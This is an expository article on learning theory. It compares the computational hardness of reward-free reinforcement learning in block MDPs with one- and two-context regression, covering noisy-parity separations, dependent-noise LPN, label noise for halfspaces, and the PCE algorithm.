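The simulator prepares all the rows in advance, with masks b₁, …, b_H. Each bit needs a separate row for every observation that involves it, which comes to 210 rows for 20 steps. After the agent guesses b₁, the simulator adds the guess to the masks of the later rows for that bit, so each mask becomes 0 if the guess was right and 1 if it was wrong. It does the same for every later guess and shuffles the rows for past guesses before showing them.

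Regression is harder here than in the warm-up because there are more hidden states. Suppose the agent has guessed at random twice and the label is 1 if exactly one guess was right. The label is then the sum of the two recorded results, but it is uncorrelated with either result alone. To remove the mask, the learner must add both rows to the label. If the rows' noise bits were independent with bias 0.01, their sum would have bias 0.0002, and regression would lose its advantage over RL.

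Golowich and colleagues solve this problem by making the noise bits within an observation depend on one another. With probability 2δ, all of the noise bits in the main rows are 0. Otherwise, each is an independent fair coin toss. For δ = 0.01, all the main rows are correct in 2 per cent of observations and useless in the other 98 per cent. The sum of any selection of these rows is correct with probability 0.02 + 0.98/2 = 0.51, so its bias stays at 0.01 however many rows the learner adds.

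They then prove that every label function that is not nearly constant correlates with one of a few sums. Each sum adds the results in the first m rows, with or without the current bit. At step 3 there are only five such sums, so the learner can try them all. But the correlation may be as small as 2^(−O(H²)), so the argument works only if the horizon grows slowly.

### Batches with dependent noise

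The simulator needs many rows for each episode, and their noise is not independent because some rows share a mask. Dependent noise can make LPN easy. For example, suppose samples come in batches of three and exactly one label in each batch is wrong. The sum of the three labels is always wrong, so the learner can flip it to get an exact linear equation from each batch and find k by Gaussian elimination. In 2011, Arora and Ge extended this attack to many other noise patterns.

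A lemma in the 2024 paper identifies a kind of dependence that leaves the problem hard. A distribution over m noise bits is an η-Santha–Vazirani source if each bit, given any values of the bits before it, is 1 with probability between 1/2 − η and 1/2 + η. The noise in the one-out-of-three example fails this condition for every η below 1/2, because the first two bits determine the third. The lemma applies if η is below 1/2^(m+3). It turns m ordinary LPN samples with bias

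2^(m+2)·η

into one batch with the required noise, so learning from such batches is at least as hard as ordinary LPN at that bias.

In the warm-up, the two masked parities have noise b + e₁ and b + e₂. Given the first noise bit, the second has a bias of at most 0.0002. The lemma with m = 2 implies that learning from such pairs is at least as hard as LPN with bias 0.0032. The simulation above gives the exact value, 0.0002, but the lemma also covers the larger, more complicated batches in the full proof.

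Golowich and colleagues show that the simpler approach of adding independent noise to ordinary samples cannot produce a batch with the right distribution, even when the batch is just a pair. If the original samples have bias x, the sum of two noise bits has bias 2x², and more independent noise can only reduce it. To reach the required bias of 0.0002, x would have to be at least 0.01, the noise level of the original observations. We could then conclude nothing about the noisier problem from the reduction.

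The program instead has to add noise that depends on the earlier noise bits in the batch, which it has no access to. But each of those bits equals z + ⟨u, k⟩ for a known string u and label z, so the program can use the same trick as for the encryption. It adds a random selection of earlier samples and a random bit to the new sample, which adds the earlier samples' noise without requiring its value. Golowich and colleagues prove that when the noise is sufficiently close to a fair coin toss, there is always a way to make this random choice that gives exactly the right distribution.

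The factor 2^(m+2) is large. Even without the encryptions, a horizon of 20 gives 210 rows and a factor of 2²¹². *Hardness and Algorithms for Batch LPN under Dependent Noise* (Li, Mao and Zhou, 2025) reduces the factor's growth from about 2ᵐ to about 2^(m/2). It also extends Arora and Ge's attack to noise distributions in which at least one pattern is sufficiently rare. Since m grows with H², the improved factor is still exponential in H².

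### Chaining the reductions

The two halves of the proof show that regression is about as hard as LPN with bias δ, and that reward-free RL is at least as hard as LPN with a bias close to δ². This does not yet rule out that RL and regression are equally hard, because the best algorithms for LPN might slow down only polynomially when the bias drops from δ to δ². Exhaustive search, for example, slows down by a factor of 1/δ², which is polynomial in 1/δ.

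Golowich and colleagues therefore apply the reductions repeatedly. Suppose reward-free RL is never harder than regression by more than a polynomial factor. An algorithm for LPN with bias δ gives a regression algorithm, which by assumption gives an RL algorithm, which in turn gives an algorithm for LPN with bias close to δ². Each later round starts from the bias reached in the previous one.

The first round starts at bias 2^(−(log n)^(3/4)), where an algorithm by Lyubashevsky solves LPN in time 2^(O(n/log log n)). For n = 65,536, this bias is 2⁻⁸. If each round squared the bias exactly, eleven rounds would reach 2^(−16,384), the bias in the hardness assumption. Each round multiplies the running time by a polynomial in n and 1/δ. The exponent of the bias doubles each round, so the earlier exponents, 8 + 16 + … + 8,192, sum to less than 16,384. The total running time therefore stays at 2^(O(n/log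 log n)), which contradicts the assumption.

The chain also explains why the proof must start with an algorithm that uses few samples and keep the number of samples small in every later round. The regression step produces LPN samples whose exact noise level is unknown, but the simulation needs the exact level. Trying possible levels multiplies the running time by about the number of samples. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm uses too many samples for this, so the proof starts with Lyubashevsky's, which needs only slightly more than n samples.

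The number of rounds also depends on n, so the argument yields a different program for each n instead of one algorithm for all n. To get a contradiction, Golowich and colleagues must assume that LPN is hard even for algorithms given a polynomial-length hint for each n. They know of no natural learning problem that such hints make asymptotically easier.

### The theorem and its limits

By the theorem, if the LPN assumption holds, then for every constant C there is a family of block MDPs for which some regression algorithm reaches accuracy 1/(HSA)^C. However, no reward-free RL algorithm for this family finds a policy cover with α ≥ 1/(HSA)^C while keeping both its running time and its number of samples within a factor K^C of those of regression. Here K bounds the size of the environment, including log |Φ| and the length of an observation. The theorem also places similar limits on the size of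 the programs and of the policies they return.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether an RL algorithm could match the running time of regression by using many more samples. The obstacle is still computational, because slow algorithms can find a policy cover in these environments from polynomially many samples.

The theorem covers only reward-free RL. Golowich and colleagues set the horizon H to (log n)^(1/3) to limit factors such as 2^(O(H²)), so a horizon of 20 corresponds to n = 2^8,000. In such short episodes, a reward-directed agent can play randomly until it gets every guess right. This takes about 2^H episodes, which is fewer than n and negligible compared with the running time of regression. The rewards it finds then provide the labels that reward-free RL lacks. A separation for reward-directed RL would need longer horizons, and therefore a proof without factors exponential in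 H².

Regression and RL are also both slow in this construction, and the gap between them is small in comparison. Golowich and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an RL algorithm whose running time is at most the square of regression's, so if regression took 2⁵⁰ steps, RL might take no more than 2¹⁰⁰. The strongest possible result would be a class for which regression takes polynomial time and RL is as hard as breaking a cryptographic system. One obstacle to finding such a class is that theorists know very few rich classes with polynomial-time regression.

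The regression algorithm in the theorem only has to handle observations that the environment produces. It finds the key from the masked parities, which inputs from an arbitrary distribution might not contain.

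## Which input distributions and label noise the supervised learner must handle

The noisy-parity separation restricts the inputs, so it compares RL with an easier task than one-context regression over Φ. A claim that a class is easy to learn therefore has to specify the inputs. It also has to specify how noisy the labels may be, since some classes are easy to learn from exact labels but apparently hard to learn from noisy ones.

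### Arbitrary and fixed distributions

One-context regression over Φ is distribution-free, meaning that the learner must succeed for every input distribution D. In fixed-distribution regression, the learner knows D in advance and may fail on all other distributions. A common choice for D is the uniform distribution over n-bit strings.

The input distribution and label noise can determine whether a class is efficiently learnable. A halfspace, or linear threshold function, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its input's coordinates exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) recounts that predicting nearly as well as the best halfspace is intractable in the worst case if the labels can be arbitrary. Many faster algorithms rely on a particular input distribution. For example, a learner can exploit the fact that low-degree polynomials approximate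 halfspaces well on uniform bit strings.

Much milder restrictions on D can also help. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study samplable distributions, which a polynomial-size circuit can generate from random bits. They construct a class that takes exponentially many examples to learn under arbitrary distributions but only polynomial time under samplable ones. The functions in the class take arbitrary values on a huge set of strings and are 0 everywhere else. Small circuits can hardly ever produce strings in this set, apart from a limited number built into the circuit. The learner has to see a large share of the set if D is uniform over it, but under a samplable D, nearly all inputs from the set are repeats of a few strings, whose labels the learner can memorize.

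The functions in this class are too complex to evaluate quickly. For functions that can be evaluated quickly, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar gap in running time, but they have to assume that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) and that some set of hard-to-produce strings has a fast membership test. They also show that for some classes, loosening the restriction slightly, from circuits of size s to circuits about n·log s times larger, raises the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential.

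### Distributions that an environment can produce

An RL agent needs a learner that can cope with more than one distribution, but not necessarily with all of them. In a block MDP, the agent's actions affect how likely each hidden state is. Once the environment is in hidden state s at step h, however, it draws the observation from O_h(x | s), whatever happened before. The probability that policy π produces observation x at step h is therefore

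P^π(x) = Σ d_h^π(s)·O_h(x | s),

where the sum runs over the hidden states s. Only the weights d_h^π(s) depend on the policy. Every policy's observations at step h are a mixture of the same few emission distributions.

In the maze with eight rooms, a policy affects the distribution of images at a given step only through the probabilities of being in each room, so eight numbers describe its effect even though each image has 10,000 pixels. Suppose room 5 produces a certain image with probability 0.001. A policy that is in room 5 half the time sees this image with probability 0.0005, and a policy that is there 5 per cent of the time sees it with probability 0.00005. Every other image of room 5 also becomes ten times rarer, so the distribution of images within the room is the same under both policies.

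A learner for one fixed distribution may fail when the policy changes how often each hidden state is reached. Suppose observations are strings of 101 bits, and the hidden state records whether ones or zeros are in the majority. Within each state, all strings with that majority are equally likely. If a policy reaches both states equally often, the strings are uniformly random, with 50.5 ones on average. If it reaches the majority-ones state 90 per cent of the time, the average rises to nearly 54, and a guarantee for uniform strings no longer applies.

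Golowich and colleagues define a regression problem for a family of environments, which can be called environment-realizable regression. The samples come from one step of one environment in the family. The observations are drawn from a mixture of that step's emission distributions with arbitrary weights, and the mean label depends only on the hidden state, which that environment's decoder recovers from the observation. The learner knows the family but not the environment, the weights or the function that gives the mean label. Restricting the samples to a single step loses little generality, because a learner with data from several steps can sort the samples by step and solve each problem separately.

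They defend this definition by arguing that any natural dataset an RL algorithm builds probably satisfies it. The reductions for single-step episodes, for data that cover every policy, and for deterministic transitions need only this kind of regression. But a carelessly designed algorithm can violate the definition. If it discards all dark images, it changes the distribution of images within each room. The labels can also violate the definition. Suppose the robot moves east only when the image is bright, and the label records whether it ends up in room 5. The mean label then depends on the brightness as well as the room. Fitted Q-Iteration avoids this problem by using random actions and running a separate regression for each action.

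### Why the separation is not about a concept class alone

In the two-step version of the noisy-parity construction, the regression algorithm finds the key by adding the label to the masked parity. But the decoder reads only the encryption, so an input still decodes to the hidden bit b when random bits replace the masked parity. An algorithm for regression over Φ therefore has to handle such inputs.

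The learner could use the encryption instead, since it consists of further masked parities, but these are much noisier. With δ = 0.01, the noise in each of them has bias 0.0002. If the label agrees with b in 75 per cent of samples, adding it to one of these parities gives a bias of 2 × 0.0002 × 0.25 = 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for the original masked parity. This is worse than the RL agent's bias of 0.0002, which it gets by adding its two observations, so the argument that regression is easier no longer works.

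An adversary could also choose inputs that contain masked parities for one key and labels that follow the decoder for another, so that adding the two reveals nothing useful. Environment-realizable regression excludes this case because the observations and labels must come from the same environment. Requiring samplability would not exclude either this case or the inputs with random bits, because a small circuit with the keys built in can generate both.

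The theorem therefore separates RL from regression for a family of environments, whereas the original question was about a concept class and distribution-free regression over it. Distribution-free regression is the natural comparison because the reduction from regression to RL can turn any input distribution into an environment. But moving from the family to the whole class makes both problems harder, because the regression algorithm must handle inputs without masked parities and the RL algorithm must handle environments that produce such inputs. The theorem does not show which problem's difficulty increases more.

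As of early December 2026, the concept-class version of the question appears to be open for block MDPs. Golowich and colleagues also prove, under a different cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce RL to regression in general. But regression is itself intractable for the class they use, so this result does not settle the question either.

### Exact and noisy labels

Noisy labels can make learning much harder, even on the same inputs. Parities are the standard example, because Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from exact labels. Suppose the strings 110, 011 and 100 have labels 1, 0 and 1. The first bit of the secret must be 1 because 100 has label 1, and the other two labels then imply that the remaining bits are 0, so the secret is 100. If several secrets fit the data, the learner can output any of them, because a parity that agrees with enough examples also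 predicts well on fresh inputs from the same distribution. Parities are therefore efficiently PAC-learnable under every input distribution.

If the label of 100 is flipped to 0, the same calculation gives 011, which is wrong in every position. A learner can work around a few errors by solving many small sets of equations and testing each answer on fresh data. With 100 bits and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the probability that a set of 100 equations has no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With a third of the labels wrong, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

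RL can turn the easy problem into the hard one even without exploration. An example is a single-step version of the parity-guessing environment described earlier, in which a right guess earns a reward with probability 2/3 and a wrong one with probability 1/3. The agent can take its guess as the label if it receives the reward and the opposite bit if it doesn't. This label is correct with probability 2/3 whatever the agent guesses, so finding a good policy means learning a parity from noisy labels.

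If noisy parities are as hard to learn as theorists believe, efficient PAC learning from exact labels does not imply efficient RL, even with a horizon of one. The gap comes from the difference between exact and noisy labels rather than from sequential decisions. One-context regression is a better comparison because its definition allows noise, and it is equivalent to RL at horizon one.

In an environment with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, an agent that compares action sequences gets labels that are either exact or coin tosses. Suppose there are two hidden states per step and the decoder is a parity of 100 bits. With 200 samples, the agent can check whether any parity, or the opposite of one, fits all the labels. Coin-toss labels would pass this test with probability at most 2^(−99). The rewards may be random, but the agent can average them by repeating the same action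 sequence. Gaussian elimination is therefore enough to make RL efficient in these environments, even though regression over parities is apparently hard in general.

### Linear threshold functions

Halfspaces are a rich class that can remain easy to learn when the labels are noisy. With exact labels, each example gives a linear inequality on the unknown weights. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) notes that linear programming then learns halfspaces in d dimensions to error ε from about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, under any input distribution.

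A flipped label gives a false inequality, so linear programming can fail just as Gaussian elimination does. But other algorithms learn halfspaces in polynomial time under any input distribution if every label is flipped independently with the same probability η < 1/2. According to *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017), Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found the first such algorithm, and Cohen showed that the learner can return a halfspace instead of a more complicated predictor.

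Noise does little harm to algorithms that use only averages over many examples, such as the correlation between the label and one coordinate. Flipping each label with probability η multiplies every such correlation by 1 − 2η. If η = 1/3, the correlations shrink to a third, and the learner needs about nine times as many examples to measure them equally well. Kearns proved that a learner can convert any algorithm of this kind, called a statistical query algorithm, into one that tolerates random flips, with at most a polynomial increase in running time and number of examples. Averages are of little use for learning parities on uniform strings. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that tests the wrong subset of bits sees no correlation with the label.

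One-context regression allows slightly more general noise than flipping every label with the same probability. With two hidden states, the label could be 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 0, so that 10 per cent of labels are wrong in state 1 and 40 per cent in state 0. The learner can equalize these error rates by changing each label 1 to 0 with probability 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23 per cent, where 1.3 is the sum of 0.9 and 0.4. In state 1, the new label is 1 with probability 0.9/1.3, or about 69 per cent. In state 0, it is 0 with probability 1 − 0.4/1.3, which is also about 69 per cent. The noise is now equal in both states, and a standard algorithm can find an accurate halfspace.

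If the sum of the two probabilities is below 1, the learner changes some zeros to ones instead. The learner isn't given the sum, but it can try closely spaced values, reverse the labels if necessary, and keep the predictor that does best on fresh data. It turns a halfspace into a regression predictor by averaging the original labels on each side. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, a constant predictor is already accurate. One-context regression over halfspaces therefore takes polynomial time under every input distribution, and so does RL with single-step episodes.

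This changes if the noise varies within each side of the halfspace. Suppose the halfspace separates two groups of rooms, and the usual outcome of a move depends only on the group, but the outcome is unusual 10 per cent of the time in some rooms and 40 per cent in others. This is an example of Massart noise, where each input can have its own noise rate up to a bound η. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most η + ε under any input distribution. Researchers had asked for such an algorithm since 1988, and before this paper no efficient algorithm was known to do even slightly better than guessing, even for simple OR-formulas.

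The guarantee, however, depends on the highest noise rate. If 95 per cent of the images come from rooms with 10 per cent noise and the rest from rooms with 40 per cent noise, the true halfspace mispredicts only 11.5 per cent of labels, but the guarantee allows an error slightly above 40 per cent. This guarantee is too weak for one-context regression, which requires an accurate estimate of the mean label. A decoder for this maze would have to distinguish the rooms with different noise rates, which a single halfspace cannot do.

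Learning halfspaces is again hard in the worst case in the agnostic setting, where the labels need not follow any halfspace. If an RL algorithm needs only one-context regression over halfspaces, a polynomial-time program can replace its oracle, but probably no efficient program can do so in the worst case if the oracle must fit halfspaces to arbitrary labels. Some algorithms do assume more than realizable regression. *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, for example, uses a broader oracle that takes a data distribution and a loss function as inputs.

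## Predicting from pairs of observations

In the two-step bit-addition environment, one-context regression doesn't help an agent without rewards, because a single observation contains no information about the action before it. A pair of consecutive observations is more informative, because the second bit is always the sum of the first bit and the action.

In February 2025, Rohatgi and Foster proved that regression on pairs of observations is sufficient for reward-free RL in every block MDP with episodic access. They also proved that it is necessary for almost every concept class, which makes it the first known minimal oracle for this problem.

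### Two-context regression

In two-context regression over Φ, the learner receives independent samples (x₁, x₂, y), where y is 0 or 1 and

E[y | x₁, x₂] = f(φ*(x₁), φ*(x₂))

for some decoder φ* in Φ and some unknown function f from pairs of hidden states to [0, 1]. The requirements on the predictor are the same as in one-context regression, with the error measured on fresh pairs.

The definition also requires the observations x₁ and x₂ to be independent given the hidden state φ*(x₁), and independent given φ*(x₂). In the maze, two consecutive images satisfy this condition if the robot chooses its move without looking at the first image. The condition fails if the robot moves east only when the first image is bright, because the brightness of that image then helps to predict the second even when the first room is known.

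Predicting from pairs takes few extra samples, and the difficulty is again running time. The function f has S² values instead of S, which raises the number of samples that brute force needs for the decision trees in the maze from about 9,400 to about 15,000, up to a constant factor.

Two-context regression is at least as hard as one-context regression, because a two-context learner can also solve one-context problems. A program can pair every observation with the same second observation, which is independent of the first because it never changes, and then ignore the second input.

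### Telling real transitions from fake ones

Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm, PCE, simplifies and extends HOMER, which Misra, Henaff, Krishnamurthy and Langford published in 2020. It builds policy covers one step at a time. Once it has covers for steps 1 to h, it finds one for step h + 1 as follows:

1. For each action a, it collects equal numbers of real and fake transitions. For a real transition, it reaches step h with a random policy from the cover, plays a, and stores the observations before and after with the label 1. For a fake transition, it takes the earlier observation from one episode and the later observation from another, in which it played a random action at step h. These pairs get the label 0.
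2. It uses two-context regression to predict the label from the pair, with a separate regression for each action.
3. It draws test observations from step h and candidate observations from step h + 1. It puts two candidates in the same group if the predictor gives them nearly the same output with every test observation and every action.
4. It picks one representative x̄ per group and defines an artificial reward for reaching observations similar to x̄.
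5. For each of these rewards, it searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. These policies form the cover for step h + 1.

Let s and s′ be the hidden states of the earlier and later observation. The ideal predictor for action a returns

P(s′ | s, a) / (P(s′ | s, a) + F(s′)),

where F(s′) is the share of fake transitions that end in s′. In the maze, suppose that moving east from room 4 leads to room 5 with probability 0.9, and that 10 per cent of fake transitions end in room 5. For an image of room 4 followed by an image of room 5, the ideal output is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If room 2 has no door to room 5, the output for an image of room 2 followed by one of room 5 is 0.

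The probabilities of the individual images cancel because an image of room 5 is equally likely in real and fake transitions to that room. The mean label therefore depends only on the two hidden states, as two-context regression requires. The independence condition also holds because the algorithm fixes the action before receiving the earlier observation.

The artificial reward for an observation x is

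max(0, 1 − d(x, x̄)/γ),

where d(x, x̄) is the largest difference between the predictor's outputs for x and for x̄, over all test observations and actions. The tolerance γ allows for small errors in the predictor. An observation that the predictor treats exactly like x̄ earns 1, and one that differs by γ or more earns nothing.

### A worked example with hidden bits

Suppose the agent collects 500 real and 500 fake pairs for action 0 in the bit-addition environment. Action 0 leaves the hidden bit unchanged, so the two bits agree in every real pair. In the fake pairs, the bits come from separate episodes and agree about half the time. About 750 pairs therefore have equal bits, 500 of them real, and about 250 have different bits, all fake. The ideal predictor returns 2/3 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. For action 1, which flips the bit, the two outputs swap.

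Always predicting 1/2 gives a mean squared error of 1/12 here, so an oracle with a smaller error must have learned something about the hidden bits.

For a test observation with bit 0 and action 0, the predictor returns 2/3 if the next observation has bit 0 and 0 if it has bit 1. Because these outputs differ, the algorithm puts the two kinds of observation in different groups, although it cannot determine which group corresponds to which bit.

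Suppose one of the artificial rewards is 1 for next observations with bit 0. The agent can now play each action many times and use one-context regression to predict this reward from the first observation. Action 0 earns the reward exactly when the first bit is 0, and action 1 exactly when it is 1, so the labels for each action reveal the first bit. Before the agent had the groups, no label could do this. The best policy for this reward plays the action equal to the first bit and always reaches an observation with bit 0. The best policy for the other reward plays the opposite action and always reaches bit 1, so the two policies form a perfect cover.

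The example assumes an accurate predictor. In the noisy-parity version of this environment, a two-context learner has to find the secret key from the same very noisy equations as the RL agent. This makes both problems hard, so the new theorem is consistent with the separation.

### Why reaching each group is enough

A group can contain several hidden states. Suppose every move that can lead to room 3 or room 7 is twice as likely to lead to room 3. If a certain move leads to them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and they are the destinations in 20 and 10 per cent of the fake transitions, the ideal predictor returns 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for room 3 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for room 7. The outputs agree for every other move too, so no amount of data of this kind will separate the two rooms.

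This does no harm, because every policy reaches room 3 twice as often as room 7 at this step, so a policy that maximizes the chance of reaching either room also maximizes the chance of reaching each one. Misra and others called such states kinematically inseparable. In general, two states get the same ideal outputs only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same under every policy. If the same actions have different effects in the two rooms, the difference will appear in the pairs that the agent collects at the next step.

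The 2019 algorithm of Du and colleagues had to assume that such rooms do not exist.

### Policy Search by Dynamic Programming

PCE finds the policy for each artificial reward with Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell, Kakade, Schneider and Ng introduced in 2003. PSDP starts at step h, the last step before the reward. The agent reaches step h with a policy drawn at random from the cover for that step, plays a random action, and records the reward of the next observation. For each action, a one-context regression predicts the reward from the observation at step h. From then on, the agent plays the action with the highest predicted reward when it reaches step h.

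PSDP then moves back to step h − 1. The agent uses that step's cover to reach it, plays a random action, follows the rule just learned for step h, and records the final reward. Another set of regressions gives the rule for step h − 1, and the process continues back to step 1. In the maze with four actions, a reward at step 20 requires 19 × 4 = 76 regressions.

All of these regressions are realizable because, once the agent has played a random action at some step, the rest of the episode depends on the current observation only through its hidden state, whatever policy the agent follows afterward. Fitted Q-Iteration has the same property, but it builds labels from its own earlier estimates, whereas PSDP uses rewards that the agent actually collected.

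The regressions are also accurate on the hidden states that a good policy might visit, because the covers supply data from all of them. The loss in expected reward is at most proportional to H√(Aε) divided by a bound on how well the covers reach each state. HOMER's implementation of PSDP needed an additional oracle for cost-sensitive classification, but Rohatgi and Foster use a later implementation that needs only one-context regression, which a two-context oracle can provide.

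### Hidden states that are hard to reach

Misra and others proved their guarantee for HOMER assuming reachability, which means that for each hidden state, some policy reaches it with a probability that isn't too small. The guarantee requires more episodes as this probability shrinks.

Ignoring hard-to-reach rooms is more difficult than usual because the algorithm learns its rewards from data. If room 8 is hard to reach, the predictor was trained on almost no images of it and may treat them like images of room 5. PSDP might then return a policy that earns the reward for room 5 by going to room 8.

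But that policy reaches room 8 more often than the agent's earlier policies did. PCE therefore repeats the procedure S·H times, each time using all the policies found so far to help collect data. In each round, either the covers are good or some new policy reaches a hidden state that the agent had barely explored at that step. The second outcome can occur at most S·H − 1 times, so the covers are good in at least one round. The algorithm returns the policies from all rounds (apart from any oversized sets), so it doesn't have to identify which round succeeded. For the maze, this means 160 rounds and at most 25,600 policies.

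Excluding the oracle's own running time, the total running time is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ, but the polynomial is enormous. To come within 0.1 of the best possible probability for every room, PCE sets a threshold of about 0.0006, below which it treats a room as hard to reach. The oracle's error must then be smaller than the 64th power of this threshold, or less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem is useful for comparing the two problems, but it does not provide a practical algorithm.

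### From reinforcement learning back to pairs

For the converse, suppose a fast algorithm for reward-free RL exists and must be used to solve two-context regression. The reduction for single observations showed the agent x and let it guess y. Extending it by showing the agent x₁, then x₂, and then asking for a guess fails for two reasons. The chance of a good guess would depend on both observations, but in a block MDP the next step can depend only on the latest hidden state. Also, an optimal policy in a block MDP looks only at the latest observation, while a predictor for pairs needs both.

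Rohatgi and Foster instead make the second observation a possible result of the agent's action. For each sample (x₁, x₂, y), the program simulates a two-step episode. It shows the agent x₁, and the agent chooses a number a from a grid between 0 and 1. The program then shows x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise shows a special observation that marks a failure.

Let P(s′ | s) be the probability in the data that x₂ has hidden state s′ when x₁ has hidden state s, and let m = f(s, s′) be the mean label for this combination. The agent moves from s to s′ with probability

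P(s′ | s) · (1 − (a − m)² − m(1 − m)).

This depends on x₁ only through s, and the independence condition ensures that x₂ is independent of x₁ given s′. The simulated environment is therefore a block MDP. To reach s′ as often as possible, the agent should name m, so the best policy for reaching s′ predicts the label for pairs whose second observation has hidden state s′.

As an example, let the hidden states be two independent fair bits, with these mean labels:

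| | x₂ has bit 0 | x₂ has bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ has bit 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| x₁ has bit 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If x₁ has bit 0 and the agent names 0.9, it reaches a second bit of 0 with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.455. If it names 0.3, the probability is only 0.275. The best policy for reaching bit 0 names 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the first bit, and the best policy for reaching bit 1 names 0.3 or 0.6. A good policy cover contains close approximations of both policies.

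The program still has to combine these policies into one predictor. Given a new pair, it should use the policy that matches the hidden state of x₂, but it can't observe that state. For each policy π in the cover, it therefore computes the squared error (π(x₁) − y)² on fresh samples and runs a one-context regression to predict this error from x₂ alone. Under the independence condition, the mean error depends only on the hidden state of x₂, so the regression is realizable. One-context regression also reduces to reward-free RL, so the program can already solve it.

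In the example, if x₂ has bit 0, the policy for reaching bit 0 has an expected squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.385 for the other policy. The final predictor uses x₂ to choose the policy with the smallest predicted error, then returns the number that policy gives for x₁.

This reduction, like the one from one-context regression, needs the regularity condition on Φ because it uses a special observation for failures. The condition is mild, because adding two states that every decoder recognizes makes any class regular and barely changes how hard regression is. The other direction, from RL to two-context regression, works for every class.

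### The oracles of earlier algorithms

Theorists had reason to suspect that pairs of observations were the right choice. In 2024, Golowich and colleagues pointed out that regression on single observations is not enough because the agent can't always construct informative labels. They added that later algorithms had avoided this problem in two ways.

MOFFLE (Modi and others, 2021) and BRIEE (Zhang and others, 2022) use an oracle that also searches for the labels. The oracle must find a decoder that works well even for the label function it predicts worst, which makes the task a min-max problem. MusIK (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) instead predicts an action from two observations at different steps. Golowich and colleagues thought MusIK's oracle might be the right one because it resembles ordinary regression, but nobody had shown that any oracle of this kind was necessary.

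The table compares the main algorithms for block MDPs with random transitions and episodic access.

| Algorithm | Main task of the oracle | Must it return a decoder from Φ? | Assumptions about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCID (2019) | Predict a vector from one observation | Yes | Reachability and distinct histories |
| HOMER (2020) | Predict a label from two observations; choose actions with given costs | No | Reachability |
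| MOFFLE (2021) | Find a decoder that predicts well for the worst label function | Yes | Reachability |
| BRIEE (2022) | Same as MOFFLE | Yes | None |
| MusIK (2023) | Predict an action and an index from two observations | Yes | None |
| PCE (2025) | Predict a label from two observations | No | None |

The third column matters for the converse because an RL algorithm is unlikely to yield an oracle that must return a decoder. MusIK would also work with two-context regression, but only if the regression returns a decoder. Most of the earlier papers also assumed optimization oracles, whereas PCE needs only a learning oracle.

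### A question about supervised learning

For regular classes, reward-free RL and two-context regression are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Efficient one-context regression therefore implies efficient reward-free RL if and only if it implies efficient two-context regression. Whether it implies efficient two-context regression is a question about two kinds of labelled data, with no agent or exploration involved.

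There is probably no general procedure for turning a one-context learner into a two-context learner, because PCE could then use it to reduce RL to one-context regression for every class. Golowich and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can do this, assuming there are pseudorandom permutations (keyed scrambling functions) that look random to anyone without the key, even after subexponential computation. But the class in their proof is hard to learn even from single observations. Settling the question for concept classes would require finding a class that is easy to learn from single observations but hard to learn from pairs.

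Some natural classes of decoders, such as shallow decision trees, are not promising candidates. Applying a tree to the first image and then to the second amounts to applying one larger tree to the pair. In the maze, two trees of depth 3 on 10,000 pixels become a tree of depth 6 with 64 leaves on 20,000 pixels. Regression on such trees takes time n^(O(log S)), as it does for single images.

If the decoders are parities, two strings have the same hidden bit exactly when the parity of their sum is 0. So if we label each pair by whether the hidden bits agree, and flip some labels at random, the labels are an ordinary noisy parity of the summed strings.

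### Threshold decoders

Halfspaces look more promising because one-context regression over them takes polynomial time under any input distribution. Suppose there are two hidden states, and the label is 1 exactly when both observations lie inside the halfspace. Joining the two observations into one vector makes the set of positive examples an intersection of two halfspaces, one for each half of the coordinates. Rohatgi and Foster expect that two-context regression over halfspaces reduces to learning an intersection of two halfspaces from randomly flipped labels.

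Learning such intersections is a famous open problem even with exact labels. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, because a negative example lies outside at least one of the halfspaces, but the learner can't tell from the label which one. In March 2026, they gave the first algorithm that runs in less than exponential time under arbitrary distributions. Its running time in n dimensions is 2^(√n · poly(log n)).

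The algorithm of Alman and colleagues guesses random directions until one points roughly the same way as the weights of one halfspace. Almost all examples far out in this direction are then on the same side of that halfspace's boundary. If they are inside the halfspace, their labels depend only on the other halfspace, which linear programming can learn. If they are outside, nearly all their labels are negative. Either way, the algorithm gets a predictor slightly better than chance, and it combines many such predictors into an accurate one.

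*Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm under stronger conditions. No example may lie too close to either boundary, and the two-dimensional part of the input that determines the label must be independent of the rest. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) requires only the first condition, and its algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial.

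In November 2026, *Beyond Multi-Index Models* still listed the general problem for two halfspaces as open. No one has proved it hard either, at least for learners that may output any predictor. The new lower bounds in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) apply to intersections of many halfspaces, not of two.

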